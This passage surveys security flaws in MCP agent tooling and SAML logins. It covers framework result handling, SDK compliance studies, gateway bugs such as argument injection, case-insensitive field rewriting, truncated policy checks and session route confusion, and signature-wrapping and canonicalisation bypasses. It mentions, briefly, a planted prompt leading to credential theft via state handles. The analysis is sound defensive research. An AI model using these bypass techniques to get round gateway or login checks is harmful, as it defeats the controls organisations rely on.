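A tool's reply passes through several programs as well. An MCP result can contain text, structured data, an error flag, and items such as images or links. MCP's maintainers acknowledge that a server's developer can't know which of these a client will show to the model. In *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, Patodiya (2026) traced 18 specially designed results through four Python frameworks to the point where each framework hands the result to a model. All the results were valid, and no attacker was involved.

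Patodiya found 13 cases in which one framework preserved information that another lost or changed. Four involved structured data, two the error flag, and seven richer content such as links and images. Google's framework preserved everything the tests required. OpenAI's kept the error flag for the application's code but did not pass a usable marker to the model, which would have to infer from the wording that a tool had failed.

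In one test, the structured part of a result contained the decision "deny" and the text part contained "allow". A program that read the text from OpenAI's framework got "allow" by default and "deny" with a documented setting switched on. Through LangChain, a similar setting exposed both answers, so the program could detect the conflict. Across 96 observations, falling back on the text when structured data was missing raised the number of exact matches from 49 to 74. It also produced five wrong values, while reading only the structured field produced no wrong values.

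Whether a change counts as a fault depends on what the receiving program needs. OpenAI's framework failed 21 checks on rich content, but 18 of those failures disappeared when Patodiya treated an empty optional field as equivalent to a missing one. The study doesn't estimate how often such changes occur in production or whether they alter a model's decisions.

### How far the kits depart from the specification

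Parsers also disagree because the official kits leave out different parts of the specification. *Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, March 2026) compared all ten kits with the mid-2025 version of MCP and counted 275 clauses in that version. Only 59 (21.5%) are requirements that apply to everyone. Another 78 use the word MUST but apply only in certain circumstances, such as when a server uses a particular kind of connection. The other 138 are recommendations or options.

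No existing tool could analyse all ten languages, so the team converted each kit into a common format that lists its functions and the conditions under which the code calls them. For every clause, a language model searched this list, read the relevant source code and judged whether the kit implemented the clause. If its confidence was too low, it searched again with new keywords and, as a last resort, through the whole code base. The 2,750 checks cost about $542. To measure accuracy, human experts reviewed 20 flagged and 20 unflagged clauses for each kit.

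| Kit | Clauses flagged as missing (of 275) | Universal requirements among them (of 59) | Sampled flags that reviewers upheld (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 80 | 18 | 18 |
| TypeScript | 82 | 20 | 15 |
| Python | 93 | 17 | 13 |
| C# | 98 | 22 | 17 |
| Java | 106 | 24 | 18 |
| Rust | 116 | 26 | 18 |
| Kotlin | 147 | 36 | 18 |
| Ruby | 167 | 35 | 18 |
| Swift | 170 | 35 | 20 |
| PHP | 211 | 42 | 17 |

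The 1,270 flags make up 46% of all checks. Reviewers upheld 86% of the flags they sampled, which suggests that roughly 1,100 of the omissions are real. In a sample of clauses that the method had passed, 13.5% were also missing.

Two kits can treat the same change to a server's tools differently. MCP recommends that a server notify the client whenever its list of tools changes, if the server has declared that it sends such notices. The TypeScript kit sends the notice automatically when a developer updates a tool. The Python kit had a function for sending the notice but did not call it when a developer added a tool. A client could therefore keep using an old list of tools after the server had changed it.

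Yang and colleagues attribute the omissions mainly to the specification's many optional clauses, since 78% of the flags concern optional or conditional clauses. But those clauses also make up 78.5% of the specification. By the study's own counts, the kits omitted 46% of the optional and conditional clauses and 47% of the universal requirements. Marking a clause as a MUST does not seem to have made developers much more likely to implement it. Some clauses may also be the application's responsibility, in which case omitting them from a kit is not an error.

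The study's security figures deserve more caution than its counts of omissions. A language model rated 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions as exploitable, so the rating hardly separates dangerous omissions from trivial ones. The Python kit, for example, omitted a recommendation to let developers configure how often a program sends a "ping" to test a connection. Maintainers acknowledged 20 of the 26 reports the team sent them and gave five high priority.

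In November, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) did a stricter check in *MCPGuard*, examining the Python and TypeScript kits, which have more than 97 million downloads a month combined. They compared the kits' data definitions directly with MCP's schema and used a language model only for rules written in prose. They then tested each suspected gap by running the kit or reading the surrounding code. They confirmed only five of the model's 39 suggested gaps. The model had seen short extracts of code and could miss a check elsewhere in the kit. Human reviewers upheld most of the March study's flags, so this result doesn't overturn that study, but they upheld the fewest for Python and TypeScript.

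Sun and colleagues confirmed 13 gaps in the Python kit and 19 in the TypeScript kit, and the maintainers reproduced them. Most concerned the format of a value. For example, a kit accepted any string of characters as a web address. For 17 rules in MCP's schema, one kit enforced the rule and the other ignored it, so the same invalid message could pass in one language and fail in the other. In another kind of gap, a kit inserted a default value when a required field was missing, so the program behind the kit received what looked like a complete message and could not detect the omission.

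Sun and colleagues found these gaps in running servers. They sent malformed values to 32 public servers, including some from Google, Microsoft and Adobe, and all 32 accepted two malformed fields in the descriptive data that a client sends when it connects. But of the 21 servers that could handle requests for a resource, 15 rejected a malformed request, five looked for the resource and reported that it did not exist, and only one accepted the request. Developers had evidently added checks of their own where a bad value would have an immediate effect.

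MCP has an official test suite that checks whether software follows the specification. Each official kit runs the suite and publishes the results, according to Model Context Protocol. Carleton (2026), a core maintainer of MCP at Anthropic, announced that the July 2026 revision was the first to require such tests as part of the process for changing the specification. Both kits that Sun and colleagues examined passed all 42 applicable checks, but the suite exposed none of the 32 gaps. The suite mostly sends valid messages. Even a test designed to send an invalid message can fail to do so, because a test client built on an official kit may block it.

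## Can a gateway check one request and forward another?

Many companies put a gateway between their agents and their tool servers to control access in one place. They rely on the gateway to forward the same request that it checked. Guan (2026), in *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway*, describes three cases in which agentgateway, an open-source gateway, failed to do this. Aonan Guan, who leads security at the device maker Wyze Labs, found two of the flaws. The Agentic AI Foundation published the account and also hosts the project, so the account comes from people on good terms with the developers.

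### What a gateway does with a message

Suppose Ana's employer installs a gateway. When her assistant sends a booking, the gateway works out which server offers the tool and sends the call there, which is called routing. If the reservation system doesn't use MCP, the gateway translates the call into a web request it accepts. The gateway can also inspect the text, for example to stop client account numbers from leaving the company, and apply an access policy, such as a rule that Ana's department may book meeting rooms but not the boardroom.

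Most of this requires the gateway to read the JSON. Until July 2026, every MCP operation over HTTP arrived as the same kind of request at the same web address, so a request to list the tools looked like a request to move money. Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* explains that a gateway had to hold the message in memory, parse it and decide from its contents. (Tigera sells such a gateway.)

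After checking a request, the gateway can forward the original bytes or write a new message from the data it parsed. If it forwards the original, a parsing mistake can lead the gateway to a wrong decision, but the server still receives what the client sent. If it writes a new message, that message contains the mistake, and the server has no original to compare it with.

Suppose a checker in front of the gateway has approved message *m*. If the gateway passes *m* on unchanged, only the checker's reading *c*(*m*) and the server's reading *e*(*m*) have to agree. If the gateway instead rewrites the message as *g*(*m*), the server reads *e*(*g*(*m*)), so the approval also depends on how the gateway rewrites it. Rewriting can protect the programs behind the gateway, but not a checker that has already approved the original.

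### Arguments that spill out of their fields

Agentgateway can connect MCP clients to older web services described in OpenAPI, a standard format for listing the requests a service accepts. The gateway puts each argument from the tool call into the web request's path (the part of the address that identifies a resource), its query string (a list of named values at the end of the address), or its headers.

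A JSON string can safely contain almost any character, because quotation marks show where it begins and ends. In a web address, some of those characters act as punctuation, such as the ampersand, which separates one query value from the next. If Ana calls her meeting "Q&A" and the gateway copies the title unchanged into the address, the reservation system reads a meeting called "Q" and a separate field called "A". The usual fix is percent-encoding, which writes the ampersand as `%26` so that the reservation system treats it as part of the title.

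Before version 0.12.0, agentgateway did not sanitize tool arguments. According to GCVE's *GHSA-v2x6-wwfw-r2rq* (2026), an argument could add path or query parameters, or extra headers, to the request that reached the web service. The flaw, CVE-2026-29791, affected only the OpenAPI feature. The gateway parsed the tool call correctly but wrote the web request incorrectly. Sassaman and colleagues expressed this mismatch as *D*(*E*(*M*)) ≠ *M*, meaning that the receiver decodes something other than what the sender meant. A policy could therefore approve a tool call and its arguments while the web service acted on a request with additional parts.

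Once characters in an argument are read as punctuation, nothing in the request shows the web service where the argument was supposed to end, so the fix had to go into the gateway. Version 0.12.0 percent-encodes path values and the names and values in the query string. It accepts only headers that the service's OpenAPI description declares, and it stops tool arguments from replacing protected headers or headers already present.

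A researcher who uses the name spacewander tested agentgateway and three other gateway projects, Higress, LiteLLM and Unla. Guan reports that the four used different programming languages and HTTP software, and that all four let arguments alter other parts of the request. Four projects are too few to estimate how common the fault is. But when separate teams make the same mistake with different tools, the task is a more likely cause than one team's carelessness. Anyone who turns JSON into a web address has to account for their different special characters, and code that fails to do so appears to work until a value contains one of them.

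The published scores for this flaw differ. OSV's *CVE-2026-29791* (2026) gives 4.9, assuming an attack is difficult, requires an account and affects systems beyond the gateway. Tenable's *CVE-2026-29791* (2026) gives 6.5, assuming an attack is easy, requires no account and affects only the gateway. MITRE's *CVE-2026-29791* (2026) includes an assessment by the US agency CISA, which recorded no exploitation.

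### A misreading written into the message

Envoy AI Gateway, another open-source project, had a related fault even though it both received and sent MCP messages. Doyensec, which also reported the MCP Go kit's loose matching of letter case, found the fault. The standard behind MCP messages requires programs to treat "name" and "Name" as different fields. Envoy AI Gateway treated them as the same field, partly because of the Go kit and partly because of Sonic, a fast JSON library that also ignores letter case by default. If a message contained both spellings, the gateway kept the last value and wrote it into a new message under the correct spelling.

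A company might place a strict checker in front of this gateway and a strict server behind it. The checker reads the correctly spelled field, ignores the other as the standard requires, and approves the call. The server would have read the original message the same way, but it receives the gateway's version, in which the correctly spelled field holds the other field's value. The server then runs a tool that the checker never approved.

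Here the checker and the server interpret the same bytes the same way, and both follow the standard. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested pairs of parsers by sending them identical bytes and comparing their readings, but such a test would find no difference here. To find the fault, an engineer would have to compare what enters the gateway with what leaves it. The server's log would not help much, since it would show an ordinary, well-formed call.

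The same rewriting affected requests for prompts and for resources such as files, according to the advisory GCVE lists as GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg. The advisory compares the gateway to a confused deputy. The server accepts the altered message because it comes from the trusted gateway, so the sender gets a request through that the checker would have refused.

The project published the flaw on 19 May 2026 and fixed it in version 0.6.0. Doyensec traced the problem to the Go kit but also asked for changes in the gateway. It recommended that the gateway match letter case exactly and reject unknown fields in the parts of a message that the protocol reserves. It also recommended that a gateway that only routes messages avoid rewriting them unless necessary. When a gateway must rewrite a message, the advisory calls for lossless conversion with strict validation.

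### Why the Envoy flaw scored 3.7

GitLab scores this flaw 3.7 out of 10 (low), and GitHub's reviewers rated it one level higher, at moderate. The Go kit's flaw comes from the same loose matching but scored far higher.

The score is low because GitLab rated an attack as highly complex, the possible alteration of data as limited, and the harm as confined to the vulnerable component. It also assumed no loss of confidential data and no interruption of service. The complexity rating is reasonable because the flaw defeats a check only where a company has put a stricter checker in front of the gateway, and an attacker can't arrange that.

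The other two ratings fit the gateway alone better than the chain it works in. When the gateway rewrites a tool's name, the harm falls on the server behind it rather than on the gateway itself. How bad the harm is depends on what the wrongly called tool can do. It could be a nuisance, such as booking the boardroom, or something serious, such as an unapproved payment. If those two ratings are changed to reflect harm beyond the gateway and a serious alteration, and the others stay the same, the scale's formula gives 6.8.

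No single score fits every installation. The flaw undermines decisions made by a checker in front of Envoy AI Gateway. Some companies have no such checker, while others may rely on one to protect their most sensitive tools. The scale lets each company adjust a score to its own systems, but vulnerability databases usually show only the unadjusted score. A security team that fixes the highest-scoring flaws first could therefore leave this one until late, even if it relies on a checker to protect its most sensitive tools.

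### A policy that saw only the start

A gateway can also approve content it has not inspected, even if it forwards the message unchanged. To inspect a message, the gateway must hold it in memory. Very long messages could exhaust that memory and delay the traffic behind them, so gateways commonly limit how much they store. Agentgateway's operators set this limit and write policies in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for conditions such as "the message contains this word".

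Before version 1.4.0, agentgateway gave a policy only the beginning of an oversized message, up to the limit, but forwarded the whole message to the server. Guan traced the flaw to agentgateway's use of the same name, `request.body`, for both fragments and complete messages. It did not mark the fragments as incomplete. Suppose Ana pastes a long agenda into her booking, and the last page, which is past the limit, contains a client's account number. A rule against sending account numbers would not detect it, and agentgateway would forward the full agenda, including the number, to the reservation system.

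In this case, the gateway and the server work from different amounts of text. This is not strictly a parser differential, because the gateway may parse every byte it has the same way the server does. The effect is similar, though, because the server acts on something other than what the gateway approved.

From version 1.4.0, `request.body` is available only if the whole message fits within the limit. Otherwise, any condition that uses it fails with an error. A policy that needs only the beginning of the message, for instance to recognise a file type by its opening bytes, can use `request.bodyPrefix` instead.

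Even after the repair, a "deny" rule that depends on the full text doesn't block an oversized message. A deny rule blocks a message when its condition is true, and a condition that ends in an error doesn't count as true. An operator who installs the new version but keeps an old deny rule may therefore still be exposed. The project's documentation recommends "allow" or "require" rules where an error must stop the message.

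### One route's rules on another route's connection

Agentgateway's third flaw concerned where a message was sent. In the 2025 version of MCP, a client could start a session with a server and receive a session identifier, which it then included in every later request. A gateway used the identifier to find the connection it had already opened to that server.

Companies often set up several routes through one gateway, each with its own destination and access policy. In Ana's office, one route might lead to the room-booking server, which is open to everyone, and another to the payroll server, which only a few people may use. Agentgateway took the access policy from the route in the current request and the connection from the stored session, without checking that both belonged to the same route. A request could therefore be allowed under the booking route's policy and reach the payroll server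 over an existing connection.

The policy and the session store each worked as designed, but the gateway mistakenly combined information from the current request with information from the request that had opened the session. Guan reproduced the fault, and John Howard of the agentgateway team confirmed it. It affected installations that used sessions and had several destinations on different routes. The project published it as GHSA-mvgg-jvj2-4frq with a severity score of 8.1 (high).

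In version 1.4.0, agentgateway stores the name of the destination with each session. When a request tries to resume the session, the gateway rejects it if the current route selects a different destination. The developers also added an automated test to catch the fault if it returns. This check does not compare callers, and GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Envoyproxy/Ai-Gateway package* lists a separate flaw that let a different caller resume a session. GitLab's *GHSA-g53w-w6mj-hrpp* (2026) describes a related flaw in Kuadrant's MCP Gateway, where one internal path skipped the session check and let a request set its own destination.

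### What the end of sessions changed

The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 removed sessions from the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of the session identifier and of the opening exchange in which client and server agreed on a version and optional features. Each request now carries the version and feature information.

The main reasons were practical. The central complaint in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal behind the change, is that a session had no fixed meaning. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, most desktop applications kept one open from launch until closing, and web clients typically started one with each page load. A shopping cart stored in a session might last for one call or a whole day, and the server had no way to predict which. Sessions also tied a client to one copy of a server, so operators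 had to send all of that client's requests to the same machine or share session data among several.

A survey used a language model to examine the code of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers. It found that 90% made no use of the session identifier in the application itself, and only 0.7% were proxies or gateways that used it for routing. These proxies and gateways are harder to convert. For example, a gateway that starts a separate local program for each session needs another way to match requests to programs. Alexander suggests using the user's authenticated identity or a cookie.

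The change ends the third problem in Guan's account for requests that follow the new version. No protocol session can lead to an old connection, so the gateway has no stored destination to confuse with the current one. The translation and inspection problems remain, because a gateway that connects MCP to an older web service still has to turn arguments into parts of an address, and a long message can still exceed the memory limit.

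The session problem can still occur wherever the 2025 version is in use. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that four official kits, for TypeScript, Python, Go and C#, supported the new version on the day of its release. Servers that depend on sessions can stay on the old version until their developers convert them, and newer clients often support both. *The age of stateless MCP* (Toniato, 2026) describes a client that tries the new version first and returns to the old opening exchange if the server does not support it. Agentgateway 1.4.0 also handles both versions and still needs its destination check for the older traffic.

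### State that moves into the conversation

Applications still need to keep information between calls. Under the new version, a server can give the model a handle, a piece of text that identifies something the server has stored. If Ana's assistant provisionally reserves a room, the booking server might return the handle `hold_7f3a`, and the model would include it as an ordinary argument when Ana confirms. The protocol does not distinguish handles from other text.

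Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that this creates a new target, because anyone who can read or insert a handle in a conversation may be able to use it. Alexander accepts that handles will appear in more places than session identifiers did, including chat logs and instructions to other agents, but denies that this is a new kind of weakness. Some servers already accepted a session identifier without checking who had sent it.

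Alexander recommends that a server with user accounts check on every call whether the caller may use the handle. On a server that does this, Bo gains nothing by learning Ana's handle, so Kale's warning applies mainly to servers that skip the check or have no accounts. A server without accounts can check only whether the caller has the handle. For such servers, Alexander recommends handles that expire and have at least 128 bits of randomness, so that nobody can guess them.

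The protocol can't enforce any of this because it doesn't define handles. A gateway that used handles to find stored connections would need the same comparison that agentgateway added for sessions. Otherwise it could again apply one destination's rules to another destination's traffic.

### Two copies of the operation's name

The new version also introduced another way for a gateway and a server to read one request differently. Clients repeat the type of operation and its target, such as a tool, in HTTP headers. A gateway can now rely on those headers while the server acts on the JSON, which could contain different instructions.

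Model Context Protocol's proposal for the headers therefore requires any server that processes the JSON to reject a request if the header and JSON copies differ. Otherwise, according to the documentation for *StandardHeaderValidator* in Model Context Protocol's official PHP kit, a caller could show a gateway one request and the server another. The rule also applies to gateways that process the JSON.

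A tool's developer can also ask clients to copy selected arguments, such as a database's region, into headers. The proposal addresses several of the disagreements found elsewhere. It recommends comparing whole numbers by value, so that 42 matches 42.0, and limits them to the range that common floating-point formats can store exactly. Clients must encode unusual characters so that an argument can't spill over into another header. The translation code in the four gateways lacked a similar precaution.

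A gateway can safely refuse a request based on its headers alone. If the headers match the JSON, the request is for the forbidden operation, and if they don't, the server should reject it anyway. Approving a request based on its headers alone is riskier, because the gateway then relies on the server to check that they match the JSON. The decision may also depend on arguments that the headers don't include, which is partly why Tigera advises gateways to keep reading the JSON before they allow a sensitive call.

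Older versions of MCP do not require servers to compare the two copies. The proposal recommends that a gateway whose rules rely on copied values first check the protocol version stated in the request, and reject the request if the version is missing or too old.

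## How did two readings of one document defeat SAML logins?

A gateway can alter a message without the server behind it detecting the change. Digital signatures are meant to reveal such changes. The sender computes a signature from the message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signed data has not changed since. Yet for two decades researchers have kept finding software that verifies a signature correctly and then acts on data other than what it verified. Many cases involve the Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML), a standard that organisations use for logins.

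### How a SAML login works

SAML lets people log in once, to an identity provider, and then use other services without a separate password for each. Suppose Ana's employer runs an identity provider and has an account with a travel website. When Ana opens the site, it sends her browser to the identity provider with a login request. The identity provider authenticates Ana and writes an assertion, a statement of who she is, often with an expiry time and her access rights. It signs the assertion and sends it to the travel website through her browser. The website verifies the signature with the identity provider's public key, reads the name in the assertion and logs Ana in.

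The assertion needs a signature because it passes through the browser of the person it describes. Encrypting the connection keeps outsiders from reading it, but without a signature, Ana could still replace her own name with her manager's.

SAML messages use XML, a text format in which named elements contain text or other elements, forming a tree. To sign an assertion, the identity provider puts it in canonical form and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. It copies the hash and the assertion's identifier into a small block called SignedInfo, then signs that block. The signature therefore covers the assertion only through the hash, so the website has to check both that the signature matches SignedInfo and that the hash in SignedInfo matches the assertion.

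Reading Ana's name is a separate operation from verifying the signature. *On Breaking SAML* (Somorovsky, Mayer and colleagues, 2012) examined 14 SAML products and software frameworks, and in all of them one module verified signatures while another read the user's details. The first module typically returned only "valid" or "not valid", without indicating which part of the document it had checked. The second then searched the document for an assertion by its own rules. If the document contained two assertions, the first module could check one and the second could use the other.

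### Signature wrapping

Researchers had known of this weakness in messages between web services since 2005. XML's designers wanted companies to be able to copy a signed element from one document into another without breaking the signature, which is useful when several firms handle an order in turn. McIntosh and Austel (2005) pointed out in *XML Signature Element Wrapping Attacks and Countermeasures* that this made an attack possible. An element's meaning depends partly on its position in the document, but a typical signature protected only its name, attributes and contents. An attacker could move the signed element to a part of the document that the application ignores and put an unsigned element in the usual place. The application would then act on the unsigned element, even though the signature was still valid.

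McIntosh and Austel of IBM recommended that a recipient check the signed element's exact position as well as its name. This check is not enough for optional elements. If a reply address is optional, a recipient that finds none in the usual place can't tell whether the sender left it out or someone moved it. The sender therefore has to sign the element's position too.

SAML identifies the signed element by an identifier, not by its position, so it had the same problem. Somorovsky and colleagues found that 11 of the 14 systems they tested were vulnerable to signature wrapping, including Salesforce's login service and an IBM security gateway. The 14 were prominent systems, not a random sample. An attacker needed only one assertion signed by the identity provider, even an expired one, which anyone with an ordinary account could get by logging in. Signing the whole response instead of the assertion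 did not reliably prevent the attack, since three of the vulnerable systems did this.

Two of the cases show how hard the repair was. OpenSAML, a widely used library, already checked that the signed element and the assertion it read had the same identifier, and rejected documents in which two elements shared an identifier. But a bug in the underlying XML software let some duplicates through. The verifier then used the first copy in the C++ version and the last copy in the Java version, much as different parsers return different room numbers for Ana. In the other case, Salesforce responded to the researchers' report by accepting only messages with a single assertion. The researchers tested this repair by hand and found no way around it, but a few months later their automated tool found one, and Salesforce had to repair its service again.

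Microsoft's SharePoint 2010 and the open-source SimpleSAMLphp withstood every test. Of the two, the researchers could read only SimpleSAMLphp's code. It extracted each assertion from the response, checked that the signature covered that assertion, and read the user's details only from the extracted copy.

Somorovsky and colleagues turned this into a general remedy, in which the verifier passes on only the data it has hashed. For systems that need the rest of the document, they proposed that the verifier attach a random number *r* of *l* bits to the elements that the signature covers and pass *r* to the reader, which accepts only elements that carry it. An attacker can then get an unsigned assertion accepted only by forging a signature or guessing *r*, so the probability of success is at most the larger of the chance of a forgery and 2⁻ˡ. Both remedies were hard to adopt, because some applications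 need the unsigned parts that the first removes, and SAML's schema has no place for *r*.

The researchers defined a successful attack by what the reader accepts rather than what the verifier reports, because the verifier worked correctly in every wrapping case. A company that buys a security gateway to check signatures is particularly vulnerable because its own developers may not know which element the gateway checked.

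Two years after the problem was publicized, *Verification of SAML Tokens* (2014) reported that 11 of 22 implementations were still open to signature wrapping. In August 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18092* (2026) recorded the same vulnerability in Net::SAML2, a Perl library that took the user's name from the first matching element anywhere in the document. WorkOS, a login software vendor, describes essentially the same fault in two unrelated products, authentik and OneUptime.

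### Why XML needs a canonical form, and what the form leaves out

Programs can write the same XML document in different ways, such as by reordering an element's attributes or adding spaces inside a tag. These differences change the bytes but not the meaning, so a hash of the raw bytes would fail to match even if nobody had tampered with the document. *CVE-2025-54419* (Trojanowska-Korepta, 2026) explains that both sides avoid this by converting the XML to a canonical form before they hash it, with the attributes sorted and the spacing inside tags made uniform.

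Formats without a canonical form can also cause problems, because the same value can be written in several ways. *Chai* (2026) reports a login system that refused the usual spelling of a revoked token but accepted an equivalent one until the token expired, so logging out did not fully work. Web addresses can also encode the same text in more than one way, which caused conflicts when ruby-saml, a SAML library for Ruby, verified signatures on values it had already decoded. The maintainers solved this in 2017 by checking the original encoded text, according to the library's release notes on Ecosyste.ms.

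A canonical form also limits what the signature protects. Let *s* be the assertion that the identity provider signed, *x* the one that the website received, and *C* the conversion to canonical form. A valid signature shows that *C*(*x*) = *C*(*s*), but *x* and *s* may still differ in anything that *C* discards. If the website reads the name from *x*, it relies on its parser to ignore the same things that *C* discards. Reading the name from *C*(*x*) avoids this dependence, because that text is identical to *C*(*s*).

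In 2018 several libraries turned out to be able to read a different name from the one their signature check covered. XML allows comments, which are notes that are not part of the data, and canonicalisation usually removes them. Adding a comment to a SAML response therefore leaves its signature valid, as the login company Auth0 noted. But some libraries read an element's text only up to the first comment. If a comment was in the middle of a name, the signature check covered the whole name, but the website logged in the user whose name matched the part before the comment.

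Kelby Ludwig of Duo Security reported the flaw. CERT/CC's *Multiple SAML libraries may allow authentication bypass via incorrect XML canonicalization* (2018) lists six vulnerable libraries, among them ruby-saml and the C++ version of OpenSAML. Of the 26 vendors in the note, seven had affected products, including Duo, and 16 did not.

### Two parsers in one signature check

Seven years later, ruby-saml had a more serious flaw of this kind. The library handles the website's part of a SAML login, and other products build on it. GitHub, the code-hosting company, used it until 2014, then wrote its own SAML code, partly because ruby-saml lacked features it wanted. After outside researchers reported flaws in that code, GitHub considered returning to ruby-saml. In September 2024 ruby-saml's maintainers fixed another login bypass, so GitHub decided to examine the library more thoroughly. It invited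 selected researchers to attack test systems that used ruby-saml, and its own security team reviewed the code.

GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* reports that Peter Stöckli of GitHub and an outside researcher known as ahacker1 both noticed, while reading the code, that ruby-saml used two XML parsers to verify a single signature. The parsers were REXML, which is written in Ruby, and Nokogiri, which gives Ruby programs access to other parsing libraries. The maintainers had apparently added Nokogiri because REXML could not produce canonical XML. They kept REXML for the rest, so each of the two comparisons used one input from each parser.

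| Comparison | Taken from Nokogiri | Taken from REXML |
|---|---|---|
| Does the hash match the assertion? | the assertion, which the library then hashed | the expected hash |
| Does the signature match SignedInfo? | the SignedInfo block | the signature |

Both parsers looked for the first signature in the document. As long as they found the same one, the signature, SignedInfo block, hash and assertion belonged together. If they found different ones, the library could check a genuine signature against the genuine SignedInfo block, and a forged assertion against a hash that nobody had signed. Both checks would succeed, and the website would accept the forged assertion, even if both parsers read every name correctly.

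To prove that the two parsers could be exploited, someone had to find a document that they read differently in a way that helped an attacker. On 4 November 2024, ahacker1 reported one, drawing on earlier research into XML that changes when a program reads it and writes it out again. GitHub began to plan a defence. Eight days later, Stöckli used a fuzzer, a program that generates unusual inputs, to find a second disagreement, which the planned defence would not have stopped. GitHub Security Lab describes the causes of the two flaws as basically identical. CVE-2025-25291 involved document type declarations, which define a document's structure. CVE-2025-25292 involved namespaces, which distinguish elements that share a name but come from different standards.

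An attacker needed one valid signature made with the key the target organisation used for logins. Any employee could get one by logging in normally. In some cases, the signature could come from the identity provider's metadata, a description of the service that is sometimes signed and public. With that signature, the attacker could log in as any user. OSV's *CVE-2025-25291* (2025) gives the flaw a critical score of 9.3. The flaw affected ruby-saml up to version 1.17.0 and software built on it, including the omniauth-saml library. GitHub confirmed that an attacker could exploit the flaw in GitLab, a competing code-hosting product, and warned GitLab before publication. GitHub's website did not use ruby-saml for logins at the time.

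Past attacks would have been hard to detect. GitHub knew of no reliable trace that an attack would leave, and could only advise companies to look for SAML logins from unexpected locations.

### How the maintainers repaired it

GitHub told the library's maintainer, Sixto Martín, about both flaws on 14 November 2024. Martín replied at once, but the fix took almost four months. Removing one parser was an obvious solution, and the maintainers already wanted to do it for other reasons, but it would have broken existing programs that used the library. On 12 March 2025 they released fixed versions that kept both parsers. GitHub urged companies that depend on such libraries to help pay to maintain them.

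GitHub considered it a more basic mistake that the library didn't use the hash it had already verified than that it used two parsers. The library had extracted and verified a SignedInfo block containing the correct hash, but then searched the document again for the hash with the other parser. If it had taken the hash from the verified block, the login would have been safe even if the parsers disagreed.

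GitHub also used a tool to run ruby-saml alongside its existing code and compare the results. GitHub processes about a million SAML messages each business day, so this was a large test of compatibility, but ordinary traffic rarely exposes a parser differential.

### The incomplete repair

In March 2025, the maintainers had published repaired versions 1.18.0 and, for users on an older series, 1.12.4. That December, GitLab's *CVE-2025-66567* (2025) recorded that 1.12.4 had not completely fixed CVE-2025-25292, while 1.18.0 was safe. The new entry received a score of 9.1. A company that had installed 1.12.4 as originally advised had remained exposed for nine months.

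PortSwigger's *The Fragile Lock* explains why that version fell short. That version's two new checks rejected documents that contained a document type declaration or were not well-formed XML. They blocked an attack that PortSwigger had developed earlier, but not every document that REXML and Nokogiri parsed differently. The two parsers still shared the verification, and PortSwigger found more differences in how they handled attributes and namespaces.

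PortSwigger argues that incremental fixes can't make such libraries safe and that they need restructuring, even if that breaks compatibility. The record supports the claim about incremental fixes for 1.12.4. It is less clear that every fix short of restructuring must fail, since 1.18.0 also kept both parsers and the advisories list it as unaffected. GitHub expected a major release to remove one of the parsers, but that release had not come out by June 2026, when 1.18.1 was the newest version.

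Users may also have trouble learning that 1.12.4 is not enough. OSV's entry for CVE-2025-25291, last changed in October 2026, still lists it as a fixed version, which is correct for that flaw but does not cover the later ones. In August 2026, Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-66567* (2025) listed the status of the ruby-saml package in Ubuntu 24.04, a long-term release, as "Needs evaluation".

### When canonicalisation fails

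The same research found a flaw in the canonicalisation step. When libxml2, the XML library beneath Nokogiri, could not convert a document to canonical form, it could return an empty string. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-66568* (2025), ruby-saml treated this as a success and hashed the empty string. Every assertion that failed this way had the same hash, whatever name it contained, so comparing hashes could not tell these assertions apart.

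PortSwigger also found the flaw in php-saml and in xmlseclibs, a PHP signature library, but XMLSec Library and Shibboleth's xmlsectool did not have it. Version 1.18.0 of ruby-saml fixed the flaw. A canonical form is defined only for valid input, so a program that uses one has to stop when the conversion fails.

PortSwigger considers a signed assertion very hard to obtain for an arbitrary website, because identity providers almost never expose them and most services accept each one only once. Somorovsky and colleagues had thought one easy to get because they assumed the attacker had an account. Both are right, since an employee has an account at the company's identity provider and a stranger doesn't. But PortSwigger noted that identity providers sign other documents with the same key and publish some of them. If a library accepts a signature taken from one of these documents, the stranger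 no longer needs an account.

A flaw in Node-SAML, a JavaScript library, combined a faulty canonical form with a second parser. Contrary to the XML standard, a component used by the verifier counted text inside a rarely used kind of XML node as part of the surrounding username. The parser that later read the username dropped that text. A user could therefore put some characters of a signed username inside such a node, which removed them without invalidating the signature, and log in as someone else if the remaining characters spelled that person's username. Trojanowska-Korepta, who analysed the flaw a year after ahacker1 reported it, stresses that neither fault was exploitable alone. Without the second parser, the faulty canonical form would at worst have made the library reject some valid logins.

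The maintainers of Node-SAML left the odd canonical form in place. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-54419* (2025), they changed the library to read the user's details only from the content it has verified, and they expect this to prevent future variants too. SimpleSAMLphp already used this remedy in 2012. With it, nobody has to find every input on which two parsers differ, because the code that reads the user's details no longer parses a different document from the one that was verified.

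### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves something only about the data that the verifier read, not about the rest of the document or how another parser reads it. Somorovsky and colleagues observed that parsers can differ in this way with any data format. XML makes such differences more likely because a signature can cover any part of a document and appear almost anywhere in it. W3C, which publishes the XML standards, warns that this flexibility increases the number of possible attacks and recommends simpler use. JSON has fewer such options, but a program can make the same mistake if it verifies the canonical form of a JSON document, such as a signed agent card, and then reads the original.

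Even when the verifier and the reader use exactly the same data, the signature doesn't show that the message is new. To accept each SAML response only once, a website has to keep a list of the ones it has already received. *Chai* notes that the SAML specification does not assign this job to any one layer of the software. Some libraries keep the list themselves, while many only pass the response's identifier to the application and leave the check to it. In one widely deployed identity service, the library left the check to the applications above it, but those applications never received the assertion. As a result, the service accepted the same valid response repeatedly, even though it always rejected responses with a damaged signature.

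## How can an OAuth client deal with the wrong server, and why is MCP exposed?

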